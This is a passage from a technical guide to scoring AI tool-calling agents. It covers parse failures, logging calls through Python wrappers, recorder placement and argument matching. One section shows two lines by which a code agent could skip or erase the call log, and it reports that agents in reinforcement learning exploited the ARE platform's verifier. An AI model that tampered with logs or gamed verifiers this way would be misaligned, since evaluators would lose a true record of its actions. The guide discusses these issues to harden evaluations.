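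Wang and Sang gave 100 programming problems to Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B, a small open model that could submit its code to a testing tool. The server extracted a call from only 11 responses. Among the other 89 responses, 22 lacked the markers that the parser expected around a call, 41 had malformed JSON between the markers, and 26 failed only because of extra text after the JSON. The malformed JSON almost always involved unescaped quotation marks or line breaks in the code. In some of the 22 responses without markers, the model may not have attempted a call.

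Unexpected keys can even reverse a conclusion. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, scored models on 300 Berkeley items with a scorer that recognized only `name` as the key for the function. They then rescored the same outputs, treating `function` and `function_name` as equivalent:

| Model and added prompt | Change in accuracy, original scorer | Change after rescoring |
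|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instructions on the JSON format | +20.3 points | −9.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B, advice drawn from a larger model's runs | −11.7 points | −1.0 point |

The format instructions taught the 4B model the expected key, which made its tool use seem considerably better even though its choice of functions and arguments got worse. Chen and colleagues correct only differences that don't change the call's meaning, such as equivalent keys and argument order. They don't repair a wrong function name or fill in a missing argument, because the test should measure those errors.

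### Keeping parse failures separate

If every attempt to parse a reply fails, the parser in *AgentRobustBench* returns an empty list of calls, and the scorer counts an omitted call. The score therefore does not distinguish an agent that wrote a refund call in an unexpected format from one that never tried to make the call.

Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 single-request Berkeley items, using the parser that the serving software's documentation recommends for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The model scored 0.00. With a parser and prompt template made for the Coder models, it scored 0.96. Replacing only the parser or only the template did not raise the score, because the template determines which markers the model is instructed to write and the parser determines which markers count as a call. In the failed run, the server reported success and returned an empty list of calls, with no error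 message. Wang and Sang then applied a different extractor to the stored replies and found 97 calls, 92 of which passed the official checker.

Testing a better model doesn't necessarily expose a parser mismatch. With the mismatched parser, the server reported zero calls for all five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the programming problems, even though the number of replies that appeared to contain a call rose from 0 out of 100 for the smallest model to 80 out of 100 for the largest.

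A parse failure stored as "no call" can also produce false positives. The Berkley tests include questions that none of the available functions can answer, so the correct response is to call nothing. By EvalScope's count, these make up 1,124 of 5,106 items, about 22%. An agent that wrongly called a function on one of them would pass if the parser couldn't read the call. An agent can also pass a final-state check when the parser can't read its calls. In Wang and Sang's run of 115 τ-bench retail tasks with the mismatched parser, no calls reached the shop's tools, but the agent still passed seven tasks, presumably because those tasks required no change to the database.

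The evaluator should therefore store one of at least four outcomes for each response: the parser extracted calls, the model attempted no calls, parsing failed, or the response hit its length limit. To tell a failed parse from no attempt, the evaluator needs a second, looser test for text that resembles a call. This test will also make mistakes. When Wang and Sang checked 40 of the replies their pattern had flagged, human judges agreed that 36 contained a call.

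A parse failure should usually count against the complete system, because the customer doesn't get a refund if the application can't read the call that requests it. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the model chose the wrong action, especially if the deployed application uses a different parser from the evaluator.

Saving the raw output lets the evaluator correct a parser later. The software described in Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* makes this easy because it stores responses first and scores them in a separate step. But new parsing can't fully repair a run with several turns. If the application missed the call to `list_orders`, the agent never received the orders, which affected everything it wrote afterwards. A short test before the run takes less work than fixing the problem later. Wang and Sang send the server a request that should produce a known call,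 check the name and arguments, and repeat the request with a setting that forces a call.

### How output format affects performance

Format can change what the model writes as well as what the parser recovers. Version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard added an evaluation of format sensitivity. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code and documentation, dates the addition to 17 July 2025. EvalScope's documentation also names format sensitivity as part of version 4, but it gives no scores, and none of the 22 subsets it lists is devoted to format sensitivity.

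In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested two compact alternatives to JSON, TOON and TRON, on four benchmarks with five configurations of open models. They had to use text prompts because the providers' structured interfaces return calls only as JSON. When the models had to write their calls in the new formats, accuracy on Berkeley items that need several calls at once fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and format. In longer tasks, each unreadable call also triggered another round of reasoning, which used up much of the space the compact format had saved. Every configuration lost at least four points of average accuracy with TOON, while one, Mistral-Small-24B, did about as well with TRON as with JSON. These models had seen far more JSON in training, so the results reflect familiarity more than the inherent quality of each notation.

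Studies of reasoning problems disagree about where the cost of a format comes from. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that merely asking open models for JSON, XML or another format caused most of the loss in accuracy, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON cost little on 200 school mathematics problems, but forcing every token to fit a JSON grammar cost more:

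| Model | Accuracy lost to the grammar |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 points |

The size of the loss evidently depends on the model. Neither experiment measured tool calls, which a constraint can improve. Wang and Sang found that Llama-3.1-8B often called the function it was supposed to write instead of the tool for testing its code. Forcing calls to follow the tool's definition reduced these errors from 22 in 100 problems to none and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

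Forcing a call is riskier when the model needs to think first. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could reason freely, 51% when its answer had to be valid JSON, and 10% when it had to answer through a function call. In the function calls, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. An evaluator who forces calls to avoid parse failures may therefore make the agent perform much worse than it would in normal use.

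## Recording calls as the functions run

An evaluator can wrap each tool in code that logs every call as the program makes it, which captures the values that don't appear in the refund loop's source code.

### A wrapper in Python

```python
import copy, functools, inspect

log = []

def record(tool):
    signature = inspect.signature(tool)

    @functools.wraps(tool)
    def wrapper(*args, **kwargs):
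        bound = signature.bind(*args, **kwargs)
        entry = {"name": tool.__name__,
                 "arguments": copy.deepcopy(dict(bound.arguments))}
        log.append(entry)
        try:
            result = tool(*args, **kwargs)
        except Exception as error:
            entry["error"] = repr(error)
            raise
        entry["result"] = copy.deepcopy(result)
        return result
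    return wrapper
```

The `bind` line matches each value to the name of its parameter. The wrapper then copies the values, adds an entry to the log and runs the tool. If the tool returns a result, the wrapper adds a copy of it to the entry. If the tool raises an error, the wrapper records the error and passes it on to the agent's program, which may have code to handle it.

Copying makes no difference for `refund`, because its arguments are strings and numbers, which a function can't alter, but it matters for lists and dictionaries. Suppose the shop had a tool `refund_batch(orders)` that removed each order from the list after refunding it. Without the copy, the log entry would point to that same list, which would be empty by the end of the call. Results need copying too, because the agent's program may sort or filter the list of orders it receives.

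To record the refund task, the evaluator wraps the tools and gives the agent's program the wrapped versions:

```python
list_orders = record(list_orders)
get_order = record(get_order)
refund = record(refund)

for o in list_orders("C7"):
    if o["condition"] == "damaged":
        refund(o["id"], o["price"])

for entry in log:
    print(entry)
```

With the list of orders shortened, this prints:

```
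{'name': 'list_orders', 'arguments': {'customer_id': 'C7'}, 'result': [five orders]}
{'name': 'refund', 'arguments': {'order_id': 'A17', 'amount': 40}, 'result': 'refunded'}
{'name': 'refund', 'arguments': {'order_id': 'A22', 'amount': 25.5}, 'result': 'refunded'}
```

These are the three reference calls. The wrapper still records a call made through an alias such as `pay_back = refund`, because both names refer to the same wrapped function. It records nothing for a retry that never runs. The wrapper also works for a JSON agent, whose application decodes the arguments and calls `refund(**arguments)`. This produces the same entry as the code agent's `refund("A17", 40)`.

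The wrapper shouldn't change what the agent knows about a tool, so the `functools.wraps` line copies the tool's name and documentation to the wrapper. It also lets other software find the original parameters. Software that generates tool descriptions may still have trouble with wrapped functions. Meta's *MCP Server*, which documents how to offer the platform's simulated apps to outside agents, says the standard tool manager "gets confused" by the wrapped functions' signatures, so Meta builds the descriptions directly.

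Lost documentation can reduce an agent's score considerably. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, had three open models write scripts using stubs, short functions that stand in for the real tools. Some stubs included a handwritten description of what the tool returns, and others said only that it returned a dictionary or a list. On the same 119 tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | With return descriptions | Without |
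|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Asynchronous tools, which a program waits for with `await`, need a version of the wrapper that awaits the tool before recording the result. Calling such a tool immediately returns a placeholder, so the code above would try to log the placeholder and would miss any later error.

### Argument names and defaults

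*PEP 362* (Cannon, Seo and colleagues, 2006) proposed the signature object that the wrapper uses, and Python has included it since version 3.3. The `bind` method gives the same result for `refund("A17", 40)`, `refund("A17", amount=40)` and `refund(amount=40, order_id="A17")`, so the scorer doesn't need its own rules for positional arguments. But binding doesn't check types, so the wrapper logs `refund("A17", "40")` with the amount as a string.

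Functions written in C may give Python no information about their parameters, so the evaluator has to call them through a small Python function that names the arguments. A function defined as `refund(**fields)` accepts any named arguments, and binding puts them all in one dictionary called `fields`, which the scorer must unpack. In Anthropic's container, Claude's code passes a single dictionary to the tool, as in `query_database({"sql": ...})`, and the recording wrapper above would assign that whole dictionary to the first parameter. An application can avoid this by recording the structured request from the container, which already lists each argument by name.

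The bound arguments leave out any parameter for which the agent relied on the default. In the log above, neither refund has a currency. One more line, `bound.apply_defaults()`, would add `'currency': 'USD'` to both. (Wagner (2016) reported and fixed a fault in this method that left a call with no arguments without its defaults.)

Logging calls either with or without default values can cause a false negative. If the reference lists only the order and the amount and the scorer rejects extra arguments, a log with defaults fails. If the reference requires "USD", a log without defaults fails. The scorer can treat the log and the reference the same way, but it can only do so fully if the log contains what the agent wrote. It can add "USD" to an entry that lacks a currency, but it can't tell from a completed entry whether the agent specified one. The safest record is the arguments as written, together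 with the version of the tool definition in force at the time. Without that version, if the shop later changed its default to euros, an old entry with no currency would appear to describe a different refund.

A stub can add default values to a call before the recorder receives it. Patel and colleagues show a stub for a triangle's area with an optional `unit` parameter that defaults to `None`. The stub always passes `unit` on, so a recorder behind it would log `unit=None` even if the agent omitted it. A stub can avoid this by binding the arguments itself and passing on only those the agent supplied.

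### Attempted and completed calls

The wrapper writes its entry before it runs the tool, so the log includes calls that fail. An evaluator who logged only completed calls would often reach a different verdict:

| Event | Comparison of completed calls | Comparison of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests 400 dollars for A17, gets an error, then requests 40 | Matches the reference | One refund too many |
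| The agent tries to refund an undamaged order, and the shop's software rejects it | No sign of the attempt | An unwanted write |
| The agent requests the refund for A22, and the shop's server never answers | Missing refund | Matches, though the money may not have moved |

Completed calls are usually the better basis for judging whether the customer got the right refund. An evaluator needs the attempted calls to judge whether the agent would misuse a payment system with weaker checks. A log of attempts with an outcome for each can serve both purposes.

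A call that returns an error may still have taken effect. According to Meta's *Events*, part of the documentation for the ARE platform, each event either completes or fails as a whole, so a failed write should leave the simulated data unchanged. But a real payment service might send the money and lose the connection before confirming it. The log should therefore distinguish an explicit rejection from a timeout, which leaves the outcome unknown.

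*inspect_ai.event* describes the records kept by Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each tool call's record has separate fields for the result, the error, whether the call failed outright, whether someone cancelled the task, and the call's start and completion times.

The wrapper above misses some attempted calls. `refund` has no `price` parameter, so `refund("A17", price=40)` raises an error at the `bind` line, before the wrapper creates the log entry. The evaluator can fix this by catching the error and logging the raw arguments. A call to a nonexistent tool, such as `refund_order("A17")`, never reaches any wrapper. For a JSON agent, the application can log the unknown name when it fails to find a matching function. For a code agent, the program's error message is usually the only record of the call.

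### Nested, concurrent and repeated calls

Suppose the shop's `refund` function calls `get_order` to check the price before paying. If the evaluator has wrapped both functions, each refund can also record a `get_order` call that the agent never made. A scorer that rejects extra calls would then fail every correct run that includes a refund.

The log can prevent this by recording which call each entry ran inside. Inspect's log groups events into spans, and each span can hold its parent's identifier. The scorer should count the calls made by the agent's JSON or program and leave out those made by the tools' own code. Anthropic's interface helps with this, because each call from a program carries the identifier of the code execution that made it. Keeping only the outermost calls would fail for most code agents, because they usually submit their programs through a tool. Rai's code agents had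 only two tools, `search()` to find functions and `execute()` to run a script. In the refund run, this method would keep a single `execute` call and discard both refunds.

When agents delegate work, the evaluator must also decide whose calls to record. In one part of Gaia2, other agents operate the apps, and the main agent can only send them messages. If a support agent asked a payments agent to issue the refunds, the support agent's log would contain no refunds. To evaluate the whole system, the scorer has to include the payments agent's calls.

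Order becomes ambiguous when a program makes several calls at once. Suppose the agent starts the refund of A17 and then, without waiting, the refund of A22. The first takes three seconds and the second takes one:

| Numbered by | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A17 | A22 |
| Finish | A22 | A17 |

If the reference has one fixed sequence, only one of these logs would match it, although both describe the same run. The wrapper above numbers calls in the order they start, because it adds each entry before running the tool.

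Start order can also hide a mistake. Under the eligibility policy, the agent must check A17 before refunding it. If a program starts the check and then immediately starts the refund without waiting for an answer, the calls look correct in a log ordered by start time, but the answer can't have influenced the refund. The scorer can detect this only if the log records both start and finish times, so that it can confirm the check finished before the refund started. Clock times are also useful for tasks with deadlines. For some delayed actions in Gaia2, *ARE* accepts anything from 5 seconds before the expected time to 25 seconds after it.

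Automatic retries are harder to count. If the shop's payment library retries inside `refund`, the wrapper logs one call however many requests the library sends. If the application retries by calling the wrapped function again, the wrapper logs another call each time. An agent that correctly called `refund` once could therefore appear to have refunded A17 twice, depending on where a developer put the retry.

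Existing tools record retries in different ways. Inspect stores the number of retried model requests in one field of an event. An agent library documented by shipiit logs each retry of a tool as a separate event with an attempt number. For comparison with a reference, the evaluator should group automatic retries under one call but keep the individual attempts. If the first payment went through and only its confirmation was lost, the retry paid the customer again, for a total of 80 dollars for A17, and the grouped entry alone would not show this.

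A retry that the agent wrote or requested should count as a new call. This can happen in Anthropic's container, where a tool call that gets no answer within about four minutes raises a timeout error in the running code, and Claude typically tries again. If the shop takes five minutes to process a refund, Claude may send a second request before the first has finished. The log should include both requests, with the timeout attached to the first, so that a reviewer can decide whether the agent or the slow tool was at fault.

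### Where to put the recorder

The code that records calls can sit in several places:

| Position | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The process that runs the agent's program | Every call to a wrapped function | Calls to the original function; the whole log if the process dies |
| Behind a remote-call stub | Every request that leaves the agent's process | Calls that fail inside the stub |
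| A gateway in front of the tool servers | Requests to all connected servers | Local functions; calls between servers |
| The environment's event log | Actions by the agent, the user and the environment | Calls that fail before reaching the environment |

Recording in the same process takes the least work, and it is adequate for a JSON agent. The model supplies only names and values, and the application decides what to run. A code agent's program, by contrast, can reach anything in its process, including the recorder:

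```python
refund.__wrapped__("A17", 40)           # refunds A17 without a log entry
refund.__globals__["log"].clear()       # erases the log
```

The program could also bypass the recorder by accident. If it imports `refund` from the shop's own module, it may get the original function instead of the wrapped one. If the program runs out of memory and crashes, a log kept only in memory is lost, including its record of any refunds already made. Writing each entry to a file immediately prevents that loss, but it doesn't stop a program from editing the file.

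Deliberate tampering is a bigger concern when the score is used to train agents, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. *ARE* reports that agents in reinforcement learning experiments found ways to exploit its verifier. Meta responded by adding a check on the agents' messages.

A remote-call stub lets a process separate from the agent's program keep the log. The agent's process contains a function called `refund`, but the function only sends its name and arguments to a second process, which logs the call, contacts the shop and returns the result. Only the second process should have the shop's password, and the first should have no general network access. Otherwise the program could contact the shop directly without the call being logged.

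Anthropic's programmatic tool calling works this way, with the developer's application as the second process. According to Anthropic's overview of tool use, the vast majority of its tool-use traffic involves tools that run in the developer's own code, so the application is a natural place for the recorder. Developers can also run the sandbox themselves, but Anthropic warns that this is complex to build and maintain, partly because the two processes need a way to communicate.

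A gateway suits an agent whose tools are spread across many servers. Rai put one in front of 12 simulated servers with 42 tools and switched it between JSON calls and scripts while keeping the tasks and servers the same. A recorder at the gateway can log both kinds of agent in one format, including runs that mix the two. In one of Rai's configurations, the agent fell back to JSON calls if its script failed, which happened in 13.4% of Nemotron's runs. Separate recorders for code and JSON would have left two logs to merge for each of those runs. Liu and colleagues also collect runs from the traffic between a client program and the tool servers.

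Meta's ARE platform keeps the log in the environment itself. Each app is a Python class, and a developer turns one of its methods into a tool by adding two decorators, short labels above the function that wrap it automatically. One offers the method to the agent. The other, `@event_registered`, records each call and labels it as a read or a write. The refund tool would begin like this:

```python
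@app_tool()
@event_registered(operation_type=OperationType.WRITE)
def refund(self, order_id, amount, currency="USD"):
```

The scorer compares only calls labeled as writes, so it would ignore every refund if a developer marked `refund` as a read by mistake.

Meta's platform executes each event and stores it with its result or exception and the times it was created, scheduled and run. Where applicable, it also saves the state of the environment before and after the event. The log includes events the agent didn't cause, such as a message from a friend or an action by the user. These events can explain a call that would otherwise look wrong. If the customer cancelled her complaint about A22 halfway through the run, an evaluator could see that the agent refunded only A17 because the request had changed.

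An environment log doesn't solve every problem with running code agents. *ARE* notes that a program may block while it waits for the user, and that Python's clock must match the simulated time. Otherwise a script that slept for three minutes would wait three real minutes while the simulation's clock showed a different time. Meta has run code agents on the platform internally, but JSON remains the standard format for its tests.

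### Calls recovered from printed output

Some evaluators let the program print its calls and read them back from the text. Patel and colleagues, whose study of the Berkeley tests used echo stubs, instruct the agent to print what each stub returns as JSON. This requires no second process, but the printed text can differ from the calls in both directions:

```python
refund("A17", 40)                                           # call without output
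print('{"refund": {"order_id": "A22", "amount": 25.5}}')    # output without a call
```

A scorer that reads the output finds only the refund of A22, which never happened.

Patel and colleagues give a script zero correct calls if it ends in an error. On the refund task, a program that refunded A17 and then crashed would score the same as one that crashed on its first line, but a call log would show one completed refund. Printed output also omits start times, and a program that collects several results before printing them can list them in any order.

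The software that stores the output may also shorten it. Inspect's record of a command in a sandbox keeps at most 100 lines of output, so if an agent made 120 lookups and printed one per line, the record would omit some of them. Printed output is still useful for checking what the agent learned from its program, because it is usually all the model receives from the program.

### Real tools, simulated tools and echo stubs

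The same log entry supports different conclusions depending on what ran behind the wrapper:

| Behind the wrapper | Effect of `refund("A17", 40)` | What a correct log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool | The customer gets 40 dollars | The agent succeeded with the actual service on that occasion |
| Simulated tool | A test database records a refund | The agent's calls achieve the goal under the simulator's rules |
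| Echo stub | The function returns "A17" and 40 | The agent chose the right function and values |

Real tools give the most direct evidence because they include the delays, errors and odd data that an agent will meet in use. But tests with real tools are hard to repeat, and a faulty agent can make expensive mistakes. The data may also change. Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that included looking up stock prices, which can change between the reference run and the run under test. If an argument in a later call depends on the price, a correct agent may fail the comparison.

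Simulated tools change data that the evaluator can reset. Meta's *Apps* describes a platform whose apps keep their data inside the environment and can save their full state, so an evaluator can replay a run exactly. Saving the state matters because the same call may return something different the second time, for example when the agent checks an order before and after refunding it. The platform can also wrap a real service. For example, a weather app could fetch live data and store it for later runs.

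The conclusions depend on how closely the simulator resembles the real service. If the shop's real refund tool rejects amounts with more than two decimal places and the simulated one accepts them, an agent that passes the test can still fail with customers. Rai's simulated tools respond instantly, and he considers the lack of real servers and outside benchmarks the study's largest limitation.

An echo stub is enough when the user's request contains everything the call needs, as in "refund 40 dollars on order A17". It is fast, needs no data and can't cause harm. It works less well when one call depends on the result of another. In an example from Patel and colleagues, the agent has to calculate a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The stub returns only the radius, so the agent's script calculates the circumference itself and passes it to the next function. The calls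 are correct, but the test can't show whether the agent would have used a value that the tool returned.

On the refund task, an echo stub would make the correct program fail. `list_orders("C7")` would return the customer number instead of a list of orders, and the loop would crash when it tried to read the first order's condition. A JSON agent would get the same reply and could only guess which orders to refund. The evaluator could make `list_orders` return the five orders and leave `refund` as an echo stub. Both agents could then finish the task, but the test still couldn't show what happens when a refund fails or when the agent issues one twice.

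## Matching a function name and its arguments

Once the agent's calls are in a log, the scorer can compare them with the reference. For a single call there are five checks: the function name, missing required parameters, unknown parameters, types and values. (If the run contains several calls, the scorer must also decide which logged call to compare with which reference call, which is a separate problem.)

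### Five checks in order

The reference for the first refund lists the accepted values of each parameter:

```python
OMITTED = object()      # stands for "the agent left this parameter out"

reference = {
    "name": "refund",
    "accepted": {"order_id": ["A17"],
                 "amount":   [40],
                 "currency": ["USD", OMITTED]},
}

def check(call, reference, tool):
    args = call["arguments"]
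    fields = tool["parameters"]["properties"]

    if call["name"] != reference["name"]:
        return "wrong function"
    for name in tool["parameters"]["required"]:
        if name not in args:
            return "missing " + name
    for name in args:
        if name not in fields:
            return "unknown " + name
    for name, value in args.items():
        if not has_type(value, fields[name]["type"]):
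            return "wrong type for " + name
    for name, accepted in reference["accepted"].items():
        if args.get(name, OMITTED) not in accepted:
            return "wrong value for " + name
    return "match"
```

Here `tool` is the shop's JSON definition of `refund`, and `has_type` is a short function that compares a value with a JSON Schema type. Each of these calls fails a different check:

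| Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|
| `refund_order(order_id="A17", amount=40)` | wrong function |
| `refund(order_id="A17")` | missing amount |
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=40, price=40)` | unknown price |
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount="40")` | wrong type for amount |
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=400)` | wrong value for amount |

The comparison checks the name first because the other checks make little sense for a different function. Stopping at the first failure gives each failed call a single cause, but it hides any later errors. If an agent called `refund_order` by mistake with an amount of 400, only the wrong function would be recorded, even if the amount was also wrong. The count of wrong values therefore includes only calls that passed the other four checks.

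*RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cascade that needs no reference call. It checks that the function is in the list given to the model, that the call has all the required parameters and no unknown ones, and that the user's request supports the argument values. For example, a number must appear in the request. The method is meant for requests that a single call can answer. On the refund task, it would reject the correct refund of A17, because the agent got the 40-dollar price from `list_orders` and the customer never mentioned it.

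A call can also pass these checks and be the wrong call. Garimella and colleagues let six small models retry up to 15 times, telling them only that the last attempt had failed. The average pass rate rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but agreement with the reference calls, measured by F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), rose only from 0.511 to 0.540.

### Valid calls with wrong values

Many providers can force a model's output to fit a JSON schema. This prevents missing fields, unknown fields and wrong types, but it can't make the values correct. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the difference with OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders. The model turns each order into an object listing the items, sizes, changes and dietary constraints, together with a decision to accept the order, reject it or ask a question. Four open models processed every order twice, once with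 the schema only described in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls. With enforcement, the results were:

| Model | Fits the schema | Entirely correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B-fast | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted even though it conflicted with an allergy or diet, or included something the restaurant doesn't offer. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. In another case, a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered both with avocado. Every field in that order had a permitted type and a plausible value.

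Enforcing the schema raised the share of Llama's outputs that fit it from 68.7% to 100%, but the share of correct orders rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages of correct orders probably understate how useful the outputs were, because an order could fail just for leaving out a default size. Unsafe acceptances are better evidence of real mistakes. All four models are well behind the best current ones, so the size of the gap between valid and correct outputs matters less than the finding that valid outputs can still be wrong.

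*Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios from tool specifications, shows a similar pattern. In 223 of the 360 records with faulty arguments, the accuracy of the values was the weakest aspect. Types were the weakest in 31 and parameter names in 11.

### The Berkeley checker

The Berkeley leaderboard's checker for single requests takes the tool's description, the parsed call and a reference that lists accepted values for each parameter. The reference for the first refund would look like this:

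```json
{"refund": {"order_id": ["A17"], "amount": [40]}}
```

The function name must match exactly, and the call fails if a required parameter is missing or an unexpected one is present. Each value must then have the right type and match one of the accepted values. If a test item needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole item.

Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, includes a version of the checker and its parser. The parser treats some lines differently from Python itself:

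| Agent's text | Arguments after parsing |
|---|---|
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=40)` | order_id = "A17", amount = 40 |
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=80/2)` | order_id = "A17", amount = 40.0 |
| `refund("A17", 40)` | none |
| `refund(order_id=A17, amount=40)` | order_id = "A17", amount = 40 |

The third line is correct Python, but the parser ignores arguments without names, so the call fails for missing parameters. The fourth line would normally crash because A17 without quotation marks is an undefined variable, but the parser turns the variable's name into a string, so the call passes. These quirks matter little if the prompt asks for one call with named arguments, but they make the parser a poor choice for parsing ordinary programs.

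The checker also requires the type names used in the Berkeley tests. In the die-rolling question from Inspect Evals, the probability has the type `float` and the whole set of parameters has the type `dict`, where standard JSON Schema uses `number` and `object`. According to *Switchcraft*, a paper on choosing the cheapest adequate model for each request, the checker has no entry for either standard name and marks an item wrong if it contains one. The shop's definition gives `amount` the type `number`, so even a correct refund call would fail until the evaluator translated the definition's type names.

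Problems like this had a large effect when *Switchcraft* applied the checker to other datasets. The paper scored the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat with the Berkeley checker and with a revised one:

| Dataset | Berkeley checker | Revised checker |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, single requests | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| ConFETTI | 0.00% | 53.16% |

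The revised checker is also imperfect, although its developers tested it with unit tests, manual review and a language model. Still, a model that gets 84% on one dataset is unlikely to get nothing right on another, so a score of zero is usually a reason to inspect the scorer before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Rephrased requests and incomplete lists

A list of accepted values works only if it includes the values that correct agents produce. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested this, partly by accident. They wanted to know whether agents still made the right call when a user worded a request differently, so they took 200 Berkeley tasks and had a language model rephrase each one without changing its meaning. One of the authors reviewed 50 of the new versions and found no change in meaning or in the required values. They then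 ran nine models on both versions and scored the calls with the Berkeley method:

| Model | Original | Rephrased | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite3.1-8B-instruct | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 |
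| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 |

(The paper prints a relative drop of 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the scores it gives work out to 17%. They are also identical to GPT-4o mini's, so the row may contain a copying error.)

In one task, the user asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The accepted locations are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The rephrased request says "Miami,FL", so agents enter "Miami, FL" and fail because the list doesn't include that form. Accepting "FL" by itself is also too lenient, since it names a whole state.

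Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor trace 70 to 90 percent of the errors to mismatched argument values and conclude that most of the drop comes from the scoring method. This is plausible, but a mismatched value can also be a real mistake, and they don't report how many mismatches were harmless. They also tested the original requests with similar tools added. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 7.5 points, and the failures included agents choosing the wrong function. On these tasks, rewording requests without changing the correct answer lowered scores more than adding similar tools did.

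Adding "Miami, FL" to the list fixes one task. An evaluator can find other gaps by rephrasing each request several times, running a few models and reading the values that the scorer rejects. Rules for normalizing and comparing values can handle many of the remaining gaps.

### Exact, subset and name-only matching

Write the agent's call as (*f*, **a**) and the reference call as (*f*\*, **a**\*), where **a** and **a**\* assign values to parameters. There are three common definitions of a match:

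- Exact matching requires *f* = *f*\*, the same parameters in **a** and **a**\*, and an accepted value for each.
- Subset matching requires *f* = *f*\* and an accepted value for every parameter in **a**\*. The agent may supply others.
- Name-only matching requires *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose the reference contains only the order number and the amount:

| Agent's call | Exact | Subset | Name-only |
|---|---|---|---|
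| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=40)` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with `currency="USD"` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with `currency="EUR"` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `refund(order_id="A17", amount=400)` | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If the reference call omits the currency, exact matching wrongly fails a call that states the default currency, and subset matching wrongly passes a call that refunds in euros instead. Neither problem arises if the reference lists every parameter that could change the outcome, including those the agent should normally leave out.

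Name-only matching helps show whether an agent has trouble choosing tools or filling in their arguments. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for a method of planning tool calls. With Qwen2.5-7B on Seal-Tools, a set of tasks that need several tools, the method scored 98.4 out of 100 for agreement on tool names, but only 56.6% of its plans had the right calls and arguments. Part of the gap arises because a single wrong argument makes the whole plan count as wrong. Even so, anyone who saw only the name score would think the task was nearly solved.

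An evaluator can also apply different definitions to different parameters in the same call. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) compares most values exactly, but its reference calls use placeholders for text with no single right answer and for values that depend on earlier calls. The scorer skips those parameters, which avoids false negatives but also means it misses any errors in them.

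### Comparing values by type

Identifiers, such as order numbers and account numbers, should match exactly. "A17" and "A11" differ by one character but belong to different orders, so a similarity measure is useless for them. Arguments chosen from a fixed set of options should also match exactly. In an example from *Switchcraft*, an agent that writes "Sell" instead of "Buy" does the opposite of what the user wanted. The scorer should ignore capitalization only if the real service does. It should keep identifiers as strings, because converting "0017" to a number would make it equal to "17".

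Numbers should match by value, so that 40 equals 40.0. Programs also introduce small rounding errors. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. A scorer can allow for this by accepting *x* if |*x* − *x*\*| ≤ *ε*, where *x*\* is the reference value and *ε* is the tolerance. The tolerance has to suit the parameter. For a refund in dollars, half a cent is enough. The checker code in Llama Stack contains a constant of 0.2 for the difference allowed in real-time results, which makes sense for data that change between runs. If a scorer allowed refunds to differ by the same fraction, it would accept anything from 32 to 48 dollars when the reference value is 40.

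Boolean values need a separate type check because Python treats `True` as equal to 1. A scorer that compares only values would accept `amount=True` for a refund of one dollar. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, lists direct matching of true and false among the Berkeley rules.

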